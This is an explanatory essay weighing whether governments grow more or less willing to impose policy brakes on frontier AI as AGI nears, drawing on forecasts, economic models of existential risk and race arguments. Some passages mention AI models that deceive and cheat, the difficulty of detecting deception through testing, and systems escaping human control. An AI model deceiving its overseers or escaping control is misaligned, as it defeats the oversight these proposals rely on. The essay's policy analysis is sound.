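# Do Policy Brakes on AI Become Likelier or Weaker as AGI Approaches?

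## What a policy brake is and why its timing is disputed

A policy brake on artificial intelligence (AI) is a government measure that slows the development or release of the most capable AI systems, whether or not slowing them is its stated aim. Governments can impose brakes by law, treaty or executive order. Two examples from the United States in the summer of 2026 are a federal order that led to the withdrawal of two new models and a pause on large data centres in New York State. Companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most or all human cognitive work. Forecasters, lawyers and politicians disagree about whether governments will become more or less willing to use brakes as AGI approaches.

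Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it refers to change every few months. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all domains. Definitions of these terms vary. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems from 0 to 100% across ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. The paper states that this score does not measure economically valuable know-how or predict automation, so a system could in principle reach 100% and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

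Legal definitions can also shift the line between AGI and superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026. A summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, extends the term to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording covers an AI that only equals people, so the bill would in effect ban AGI as well.

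### Kinds of brake

The simplest brake is a training pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals the forecasting group published in August 2026, starts with a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. The group also describes gentler versions. One would require companies to devote 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving 5% for any use they choose. Another would require them to do their AI research with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

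Licensing before training means that a developer needs permission before the work begins. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes the strict form, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration's control of medicines, in which companies could develop only systems they had already shown to be safe. Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, oppose it. The Sanders and Casar bill would adopt part of this approach. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), firms would submit their plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and would need its final approval before public release. The bill also contains a training pause, since advanced development would stop until the department existed and had issued its rules.

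A block on release keeps a finished model from its users. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had launched days earlier. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no good way to sort users by nationality, so it disabled the models. The department lifted the controls at the end of the month. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, a softer restriction with a similar effect.

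Limits on data centres restrict the buildings that house the chips. On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an order that stops the state from issuing certain environmental permits to any data centre able to draw 50 megawatts or more. New York was the first state to impose such a pause. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the order has no fixed end date and runs until officials finish studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities, which Hochul expects to take about a year.

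In an international agreement, several governments accept the same limits. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, an earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States, China and other countries pace AI development together. No such agreement exists, but the Sanders and Casar bill would require the US government to seek one on superintelligence.

The definition of a brake leaves out the stated aim because a developer waiting for a permit loses the same months whatever the pause is for. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* lists the New York order's declared purposes as environmental standards, protection for electricity customers and a framework for investment in communities. Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium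 on building AI data centres for a different purpose, to buy time for federal rules on AI.

Some measures that resemble brakes fall outside the definition. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Asking for a brake does not count as one, and neither does a company's own choice to slow down. Voluntary review is also excluded, such as the order President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, which let companies decide whether the government should examine their new models (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*),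 but neither step limits what anyone may build.

### Adoption, strength and timing

The question "Will governments slow AI down?" combines three questions. The first is adoption, or whether a government takes any measure at all. The second is strength, or how much the measure slows frontier AI and for how long. The third is timing, or whether the measure takes effect early enough to matter. A forecast can be right about one and badly wrong about the others.

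New York has adopted a pause, but it is unclear how strong a brake it is. It does not apply to local permits, projects whose state applications were already complete, or facilities that mainly serve research, education, medical care or manufacturing. Developers can also build in other states. How much the pause slows frontier AI depends on how easily companies can find power and land elsewhere, and the effect may be very small. The federal order of June was far stronger, since it removed two of the world's most capable models from use, but it lasted less than three weeks. It also restricted access to models that Anthropic had already trained and did not limit the training of their successors.

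Timing is the hardest of the three to judge because it depends on an unknown deadline. AI Futures Project ties the deadline to a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for the milestone fall between 2027 and 2030, and they are confident that aggressive slowing should have begun by roughly then. They also warn that if the plan is to wait until that point, the government might change its mind, or people might not agree that AI has passed the milestone until it has passed more dangerous ones.

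Winter and Bullock see a dilemma in deciding when to regulate AI. Technology tends to change faster than the law, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem", and Winter and Bullock expect AI to be a severe case. Governments that act early, on risks they understand poorly, tend to write bad rules. For example, a 1992 US law on home audio recording was mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed, because the personal computer arrived. But hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that starts only once the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. Winter and Bullock therefore propose building the capacity to regulate now and holding off on the regulation itself.

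Some brakes don't need years of preparation, though. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could force companies to slow down today with little set-up, and the June order took effect within days. But acting quickly seems to make a brake less precise. Garekar observes that the government had no AI safety law, so it fell back on export controls. The worry was that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards, but the resulting rule was about foreigners, and it took the models away from Americans as well.

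Predictions about adoption can also become outdated quickly. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock wrote that a moratorium on data-centre construction had no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future in the United States or Europe. New York issued its order three months later. The order is temporary, executive and limited to one state, so it does not strictly refute their prediction, but it is closer to a moratorium than their wording would have led readers to expect.

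### Real and perceived nearness

"As AGI approaches" can refer to how far today's systems actually are from AGI or to how far people believe they are. Politicians can respond only to the distance they believe remains. If AGI were a year away but no legislator believed it, their votes would be the same as if it were decades away. Legislators who wrongly believed it was a year away would vote as though it were.

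The two distances can differ widely because there is no agreed way to measure the real one. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there," and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said that it had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), neither named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has put AGI two to three years away. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came years ago by some older definitions, and that two researchers announced its arrival in 2023, arguing that language models could already do things nobody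 had directly trained them to do.

People can also underestimate how close AGI is. Winter and Bullock argue that both people and institutions are slow to accept what exponential growth implies. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. If officials misjudge AI progress in the same way, they will think AGI is distant until it is very close, and a brake that depends on how close they think it is will come late even if they are willing to apply it.

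A belief that AGI is near also doesn't determine what a politician will do about it. Sanders announced his bill on the day of Astra's release, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted, and called for an immediate pause. He is very unlikely to have drafted the bill in response to a model released that day. Later that month, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would keep its lead. Both men were treating very powerful AI as a real possibility.

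Perceptions may shift suddenly after a warning shot, an AI incident that is serious enough to show a larger danger but still leaves time to respond. They may also shift through securitization, in which leaders present an issue as a threat to survival, so that measures outside normal politics seem justified.

### Why the direction matters

Some people think governments are most likely to brake when AGI looks close, because danger, incidents and job losses should be obvious by then.

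The opposing view is that governments will be least willing to brake at that point. Its supporters expect the alarm to matter less than national-security framing, fear of losing a race and the money already committed to AI.

Someone can accept part of each, for instance by expecting more brakes near AGI but weaker ones.

The chance of a brake before AGI can depend heavily on whether the monthly chance rises or falls as AGI approaches. To illustrate with invented numbers that describe no real government, suppose that AGI is 24 months away and that the government has a 1% chance of adopting a brake in each month, if it hasn't already adopted one. The chance of no brake in all 24 months is 0.99 to the 24th power, or about 79%, so the chance of a brake at some point is about 21%. If the monthly chance instead rises to 4% in the second year, in line with the first view, the total is about 46%.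 If it falls to 0.25%, in line with the second view, the total is about 14%.

| Monthly chance in the second year (invented) | Brake by month 12 | Brake by month 18 | Brake by month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 11% | 17% | 21% |
| Rises to 4% | 11% | 31% | 46% |
| Falls to 0.25% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

So the direction alone can more than triple the chance of a brake, from 14% to 46%. But these figures include brakes imposed as late as the final week before AGI. If a brake must be in place six months before AGI to do any good, only those imposed in the first 18 months count. The chance on the rising path then drops from 46% to 31%, while the chance on the falling path barely changes. If a brake needs a full year, the chance is 11% on all three paths, so the disagreement about the second year no longer matters.

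## The view that restraint becomes likelier near AGI

People who expect more policy brakes near AGI usually start from the claim that humans react to dangers they can see coming. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, made this case in a November 2023 online essay, *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. He argued against what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity. He observed that many stories about AI catastrophe assume society will miss the danger until it is too late, or see it and do very little, unless a small group of specialists steps in.

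In one such story, by Marius Hobbhahn, somebody uses an AI model to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. The researcher Stefan Schubert found this implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to be followed by bigger ones, whereas deaths from a new and poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would frighten them much more.

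Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, uses "sleepwalk bias" for the habit of forecasting as if nobody will react. One example is Marx, who predicted that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution. Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it, and forecasters confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what happens in the unusual case where nobody acts.

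He accepts that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, and claims only that forecasters expect it more often than it happens. Readers responded with the First World War, the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis as examples of sleepwalking. Counting cases doesn't settle much, because each side picks the ones it remembers. One reader pointed out that a proper test would need a representative sample of past predictions, which is hard to collect. It is therefore reasonable to suspect forecasters of sleepwalk bias, but its size hasn't been measured.

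Barnett thought the events of 2023 supported this view. President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had called an international summit, leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and Congress was holding hearings and discussing imminent legislation. These steps came while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. Barnett reasoned that governments willing to do this much about weak systems would do more about powerful ones. He expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI capabilities and public fear of losing control grew.

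Barnett estimated a 60 to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, for example by testing a model in a simulation or examining its internal workings. His estimate rose to 75 to 94% on the condition that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, arrived before 2035.

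But this is a forecast of regulation, which might not slow AI development. A testing rule acts as a policy brake only if a release has to wait for the test. Barnett opposed an indefinite worldwide pause and preferred rules that start modestly and tighten as the evidence warrants. He worried more about bad laws than about inaction. One such law was the US copyright act of 1998, which made it illegal to get around digital locks even when the copying itself was legal.

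### The objections in the replies

Several readers replied that people worried about AI catastrophe had worked hard for the measures of 2023, and that without that work the trend might stall. Another reader suggested looking at places where those people had little influence. China had regulated deepfakes, recommendation algorithms and generative AI, and the European Union had drafted its AI Act before most officials had heard of extinction risk from AI. These examples support Barnett's view that governments will regulate AI, but they give less support to his view of what governments will regulate. The same reader noted that China's standards did not focus on catastrophe, and thought that specialists had shaped the key parts of Biden's order. Barnett answered that he was not recommending complacency, and that he wanted specialists to work on the problems governments were least likely to solve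 unprompted.

A more damaging objection was that regulation might be too weak. Profitable industries have often held off effective regulation for decades, as one reader wrote of tobacco and asbestos, and another reader said that little short of a complete stop would reassure him. Barnett replied that he had never called current policies sufficient. He said governments had written them while AI had a tiny effect on the world, and his claim was about the direction in which policy was moving. He thought the demand for a complete stop came from a different disagreement, about how hard it is to make AI systems safe.

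Other readers worried that if AI begins to improve itself without human help, it could go from useful to uncontrollable in months, too fast for even fully alert lawmakers to keep up. Barnett's case assumes that capabilities grow continuously and noticeably over years, leaving time to study failures in weaker models. He gave reasons for expecting this, but if he is wrong, the rest of his argument gives little support to his conclusion.

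### What became of the evidence

Barnett's leading example, Biden's order, lasted less than 15 months. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The focus of the summits also changed. Neuron Makers contrasts the 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park, which was about safety, with the Paris summit of February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance told delegates, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity."

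The legislation that had seemed imminent was still in preparation almost three years later. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports dozens of bills in both chambers, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. A single draft can do both. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would preempt, or override, state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that in September Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws. The power to block models would be a much stronger brake than anything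 in Biden's order, which mostly required companies to report to the government.

The retreat went beyond the United States. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes how an AI bill stalled in Britain and European lawmakers delayed and trimmed the AI Act. The member of Canada's AI strategy task force who wrote in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) was one of only four people out of thirty who focused on safety.

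Some of what Barnett counted in 2023 was also easy to undo, because a government can abandon voluntary arrangements without repealing a law. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that the vast majority of safety efforts were voluntary and led by industry, with companies such as Scale AI helping the US and British safety institutes set their standards.

If Barnett's forecast means that rules tighten steadily as models improve, it did badly over its first two years. Models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, and American policy loosened. A weaker version, in which governments eventually tighten the rules, mostly when AI looks formidable, fits events better. The Trump administration, which had dropped Biden's order, imposed the brief block on two Claude models in June 2026, and nothing comparable had happened when AI was less capable.

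His numerical forecast runs until 2035 and may yet come true. Mantic's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* lists a forecasting question about whether the US will have rules for uncovering AI deception before 2035, at 82%. A question about mandatory testing of frontier models by 2028 is also at 82%, while one about requiring a licence to develop them is at 49%. Forecasts so far ahead are weak evidence, but forecasters seem more confident that the government will inspect frontier AI than that it will make companies get permission to build it.

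### From capability to law

Barnett's argument seems to need five steps between a stronger model and a stricter law, though he doesn't set them all out: capability becomes visible, people come to believe in the danger, the issue gains salience, politicians see something to gain, and measures follow. Salience here means the weight people give an issue when they vote or govern, as distinct from what they say they favour.

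People will see how capable AI is becoming only if progress is gradual enough to notice and companies show what they have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, an event after which everyone knows it is time to act. In a 2011 debate, he had pictured a small team making the decisive breakthrough in a basement. Barnett replies that this looks very unlikely because large companies now release their systems to the public as they develop them. The public could still fail to see AGI coming if a company keeps its best system to itself, or if the last stretch takes only a few months. The first of five conditions under which Schubert expects sleepwalking is that AGI arrives too fast for people to react.

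People who see a model do a week's programming in an hour may find it wonderful rather than frightening. Belief in danger will spread only if experts agree well enough for outsiders to trust them, or if something goes visibly wrong. Schubert's second condition is that nobody can easily tell whether a catastrophe is coming. He gives the financial crisis as an example and adds "possibly AGI".

People who believe AI is dangerous still have to weigh that concern against rent and hospital bills. Schubert gives climate change as an example of a danger that people can observe but voters still rank below more immediate concerns. AI may be in a similar position. The essay on extinction risk cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development, while federal policy was removing barriers for the industry.

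Barnett doubts that this step is always necessary. In reply to a reader's forecasts about public opinion, he said that regulation could still be strict in 2028 even if fewer than 10% of Americans called AI the most important issue. Officials who trust expert advice can act before voters ask them to. The June 2026 order seems to be an example, because it came within days of the models' launch, too soon for the public to have demanded it. However, a brake that depends on officials alone may be easier to lift.

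Politicians also need a reason to prioritise AI over other issues. *For AI, the Worm Has Turned*, a newsletter from the investment firm Tusk Ventures, recalls that Josh Hawley opened an antitrust investigation of Google in 2017, when he was Missouri's attorney general. The state could probably do little to Google, but Hawley had seen that his supporters wanted somebody to scrutinise large technology companies, and he is now a US senator. Tusk Ventures sees a similar turning point in Trump's request for early government access to advanced AI models. The Hawley example also shows a weakness in this step of the argument, because a politician can gain support by opposing a company without slowing it down.

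Turning political will into a working measure, the last step, requires legal powers and a rule that does what its supporters intend. Schubert's remaining conditions apply at this step: conflict between the parties, free-riding, and a problem that is technically harder than people thought. The problem in Barnett's own example may be harder in this way. One reader doubted that anyone has the tools to catch the most dangerous kinds of deception in a model. If that reader is right, a government could require deception tests and companies could pass them without being safe.

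The forecast depends on five steps, any of which could fail. If each had a hypothetical 80% chance of holding, and they were independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time. They are not really independent, since one frightening event could make people believe in the danger, push it up the agenda and make acting politically rewarding, all in the same week. But each step also takes time. If the whole sequence needs two years and AI goes from alarming to AGI in one, governments will still be growing more willing to brake when AGI arrives, too late for braking to matter.

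### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Economists have another reason to expect restraint to grow that doesn't depend on fear. People buy more safety as they get richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this idea to human extinction in a solo draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*. He drew on research on pollution, which can follow a Kuznets curve, rising while a country industrialises and falling once its people are rich enough to care about clean air.

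In the later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the chance of catastrophe per year, δ, depends on the level of technology, A, and on a policy choice, x:

δ = k × A^α × x^β, where β > α > 0 and β > 1

Here k is a constant. Technology sets the most that people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum they actually consume. At x = 1 there is no restraint. Lowering x is the brake, and it represents banning risky production or spending money on protection. Better technology raises the risk, and a lower x reduces it. Because β is larger than α, a society could always cut its risk by holding consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety.

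An imagined planner picks x to get the best balance of consumption and survival. Early on, people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot, and the planner accepts the full risk. Once restraint begins, the best policy satisfies

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

where C is consumption, v is the value of civilization's future and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. The left side is the benefit of raising consumption by a small percentage, and the right side is the expected loss from the added danger. If γ is greater than 1, as most estimates suggest, the left side shrinks as people get richer. The value of the future doesn't shrink, so the planner has to push δ down. With γ at 1 or below, the danger never falls fast enough, and catastrophe is certain in the end.

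In their illustration, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start in 1949 and assume that technology grows by 2% a year. The planner makes no sacrifice for safety until about 2049. The risk then falls slowly. Their long-run formula gives a decline of about 0.4% a year, so the risk takes some 170 years to halve. Faster growth would make the planner start sacrificing for safety sooner. Technology has to advance by about 65% from its 2024 level to reach that point, which would take about five years at 10% annual growth. But much of the wealth that makes people cautious would have to come from advanced AI itself.

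Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks more directly when a society should stop using a dangerous AI. Each further year brings growth g and a chance δ of ending the world. It is worth continuing until

δ × v(c) = g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. (This v is a different quantity from the one above.) Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, from $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 of consumption per person. With 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk is therefore 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year. At a 2% risk society should stop at once. At 1% it should carry on until the value of life reaches 10, and how long that takes depends heavily on γ.

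| γ | Years of use at 1% risk a year | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

This supports the view that restraint grows with wealth, but the effect is small over a short period. If AGI is three years away and incomes grow by 2% a year, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 falls only from about 1.7% to 1.6%. Approaching AGI may also raise the expected growth rate. Jones notes that the futures in which AI enriches people most are probably the most dangerous, and if g and δ both double, the decision to stop doesn't change. Medical gains from AI would raise the acceptable risk. In a second version of the model, where the danger comes all at once, a society with γ at 2 should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction for fast growth alone, but up to 29% if AI would also halve the death rate.

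The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection to Aschenbrenner's early version. According to a forum summary of Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, he argued that it tied risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the original formula, in which risk does rise with consumption and falls with spending on safety goods. The 2024 version makes risk rise directly with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this change answers Thorstad's objection.

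Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, thinks the model assumes away nearly the entire problem by having one planner choose for the whole world. Another reader quoted his criticism in the discussion under Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), and it applies to the later version too. By the model's reasoning, there would be no nuclear arsenals, because no planner would pay to have humanity bomb itself. Real governments bear only part of the harm they risk, politicians care about their own terms of office, and a country that fears conquest may spend on dangerous technology however rich it is.

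Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept part of this. Their argument that faster growth makes the world safer by leading to stricter policy assumes optimal policy, and they say that bad policy could weaken or even reverse the result. They also deny that their work is an argument against regulating risky technologies, since in their account growth helps largely by bringing forward the day "when regulation is severe". Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still describe wealth as raising a planner's willingness to pay for safety. In the 2019 discussion, Trammell had suggested studying a world in which each country sets its own safety spending, which is much closer to the situation governments face with AI.

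## The view that resistance hardens near AGI

Aschenbrenner's model with Trammell has a single planner who decides how much the whole world spends on safety. He was much less hopeful when he wrote about rival governments. *Situational Awareness*, the essay series he published in June 2024 after working at OpenAI, argues that the United States has to reach superintelligence before China and that the US government will end up running the effort.

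Some people, including Aschenbrenner, expect governments to resist braking near AGI and mostly approve, because slowing down close to the goal could hand a decisive technology to a rival. Others expect the same resistance but fear it, including Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, who thinks countries are talking one another out of safeguards that all of them need. The forecast is somewhat more credible because people who want opposite things share it, although both groups draw on the same few years of mostly American politics.

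### Those who welcome it

Aschenbrenner starts from military power in *The Free World Must Prevail*, his essay on China, using the Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons that he puts 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours and killed 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then matter as much as the coalition's did, and if AI systems rapidly improved themselves, a few months might be enough.

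He also thinks China could catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms or finished models. This makes delay risky even for the leading country, because China could steal a model, take fewer precautions with it, and overtake an American project that had paused to be careful.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments will take the danger seriously only when they believe superintelligence is coming, and by then they will also believe that falling months behind could mean staying behind permanently. That would give each side a reason to break a treaty. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building more gained little. He thinks a deal to stop short of superintelligence would be more like a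 deal to own no nuclear weapons at all, where the first country to cheat gains an enormous advantage.

Aschenbrenner argues against braking in a close race, but he does not oppose all braking. He wants the United States to build a lead of about two years so that it can "cash in" part of it, perhaps by delaying for six months at a critical moment or moving a large share of its computing power to safety research. If the lead were only two months, he expects the country would almost certainly not slow down. His forecast therefore depends on how far ahead the leading country thinks it is.

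David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar", makes a simpler version of the argument. On June 8, 2026, he warned on Fox Business that too much regulation could cost the United States its lead over China, which he put at only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He gave much the same warning a year earlier, when he thought the lead was smaller (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*).

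If Sacks's figures are right and China keeps going at full speed, a brake that delays American developers by three months would shrink a lead of six to nine months to three to six months, which was Sacks's estimate in 2025. A nine-month brake would eliminate the lead. But the June 2026 block on two Claude models lasted less than three weeks, so it would have shortened the lead by less than a month even if it had stopped all American progress, which it didn't. The claim is a reasonable argument against a long pause by one country but a weak one against short checks. Aschenbrenner's reasoning also implies that a larger lead should leave a little more room for caution, whereas Sacks drew the same conclusion from both estimates.

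His warning did not stop the administration from acting. The Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic four days later.

Sacks objects to state-imposed brakes. When company leaders called for a slowdown in September, he questioned why they needed the government's permission, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He doesn't rule out working with China, and suggested before Trump's trip there that the two countries might agree on some AI matters, according to Fox Business's *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*.

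### Those who fear it

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025, later revised), Abiri calls the bargain behind such warnings the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says its supporters believe that each month of extra speed adds more to national security than any oversight could, and that a country should therefore win first and write the rules afterwards.

He traces how this belief makes holding back on regulation look like a patriotic duty. Politicians and companies describe AI as a contest that only one country can win, then treat leadership in AI as the same thing as national security. A question with several reasonable answers, such as how much testing a model needs before release, becomes a question of national survival, and anyone who asks for more testing seems to be helping the enemy. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers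 with European-style rules. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override them.

Abiri finds a narrower version in China. In 2023 the government dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services, but it kept security assessments and strict rules on political content.

The patriotic argument doesn't always win. Abiri's main example is a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, but which never became law. People who use the argument can also change their minds. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI would hand power to adversaries, yet in September 2026 he called for companies to slow down together. His change is a counterexample to the view that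 resistance always hardens as AGI gets closer.

Abiri argues that the bargain is self-defeating because it depends on three assumptions he rejects, one of which is that a lead will last. He points out that on Chatbot Arena, which compares AI models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though American companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. Techniques spread through published research, leaks and people changing jobs. A country that gives up its safeguards for speed may therefore lose its lead within months and still lack the safeguards. If its rivals have done the same, all of them are more exposed than before.

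Another assumption is that regulation slows developers enough to matter. Abiri replies that well-designed rules often help innovation, and much of the research he cites is about environmental standards. This may be a good defence of regulation, but it doesn't help the case for policy brakes, because a rule that doesn't slow developers isn't a brake. Studies of pollution standards are also weak evidence about the effects of a ban on training new models, which slows developers by design.

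The remaining assumption is that reaching AGI first improves security more than rushing harms it. Abiri thinks fast, lightly governed development makes cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons more dangerous for everyone, including whoever is ahead.

He regards AGI as the bargain's most persuasive case and also its most speculative, and answers three arguments for racing towards it:

- Democracies should get there first so that they can build in their own values. Abiri replies that other countries could simply copy the result. In 2023 Meta's LLaMA model leaked online, and people have since removed the safety training from models of this kind.
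- Safety researchers need the newest systems to study. He replies that researchers already have access to models that deceive and cheat, and still can't fix them. Regulation can also leave room for research, as biologists showed in 1975, when they agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering and then carried on.
- Early leads compound, while safety discoveries help everybody, including the countries that raced. He replies that early rules on chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them.

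The last reply is the least convincing, because AGI might design better AI, whereas nobody expected chemical weapons to improve themselves. Abiri's main point about AGI is that any rules have to come before it exists, because a government can't recall or repair a powerful system that has escaped control. He also worries that a mere rumour of a rival's breakthrough could set off a crisis. He argues that the faster countries race, the less time they have to agree on limits, until force is the only option left. He cites *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of a race to superintelligence, which shows how this might happen but is not evidence that it will.

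Abiri and Aschenbrenner reach different conclusions, but both think that leads in AI may last only months. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice could be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, and Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would bring them. Benchmark scores from 2024 and 2025 can't settle whether it would, because the systems they measured were not improving themselves. The main question is whether the winner would control what it had built. If so, a lead of a few months might be worth a great deal of risk, but if the winner would probably lose control, a government would gain little by getting there first.

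Other critics think that talk of a decisive prize helps to create the race. The forum essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that he doesn't properly consider a pause and is too pessimistic about cooperation. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that neither the United States nor China would let the other reach AGI first without responding, perhaps by attacking its data centres. If so, a country that refuses to brake may face a military crisis rather than win the race.

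Three mechanisms could make governments less willing to brake as AGI approaches. Any of them could operate without the others.

### The prize looks larger as it nears

When AGI seems distant and doubtful, a government gives up little by slowing down. As officials become surer that AGI is coming, they place more value on getting it first, and as it gets closer, they have less time to recover from a delay. A country that pauses for six months when AGI is ten years away can catch up, but if AGI is a year away and a rival is six months behind, the same pause could decide who gets there first. A government could reason this way even without pressure from its military or AI companies.

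The political scientist James Fearon doubts that reaching AGI first would bring so large an advantage. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI won't let a country safely destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal, because nobody could test such an attack in real conditions and the defender could use decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. A nuclear power that came second could therefore still deter an invasion. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so Fearon's argument will restrain them only if they accept it.

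### The security state takes over

Aschenbrenner expects the decision-makers to change too. In *The Project*, a later essay in the series, he predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies might merge into it more or less voluntarily, and Congress would pay for chips and power. The trigger could be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that hacks critical systems, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated American AI companies.

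He considers proposals to license frontier models a "category error", because they assume that private companies will still be in charge. He also thinks regulators would be too slow when the situation is changing every week. He presents this mainly as a prediction, though he also thinks a government project is the only sane option. The idea gained some official support after his essays appeared. A commission that advises Congress on China formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", as *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes.

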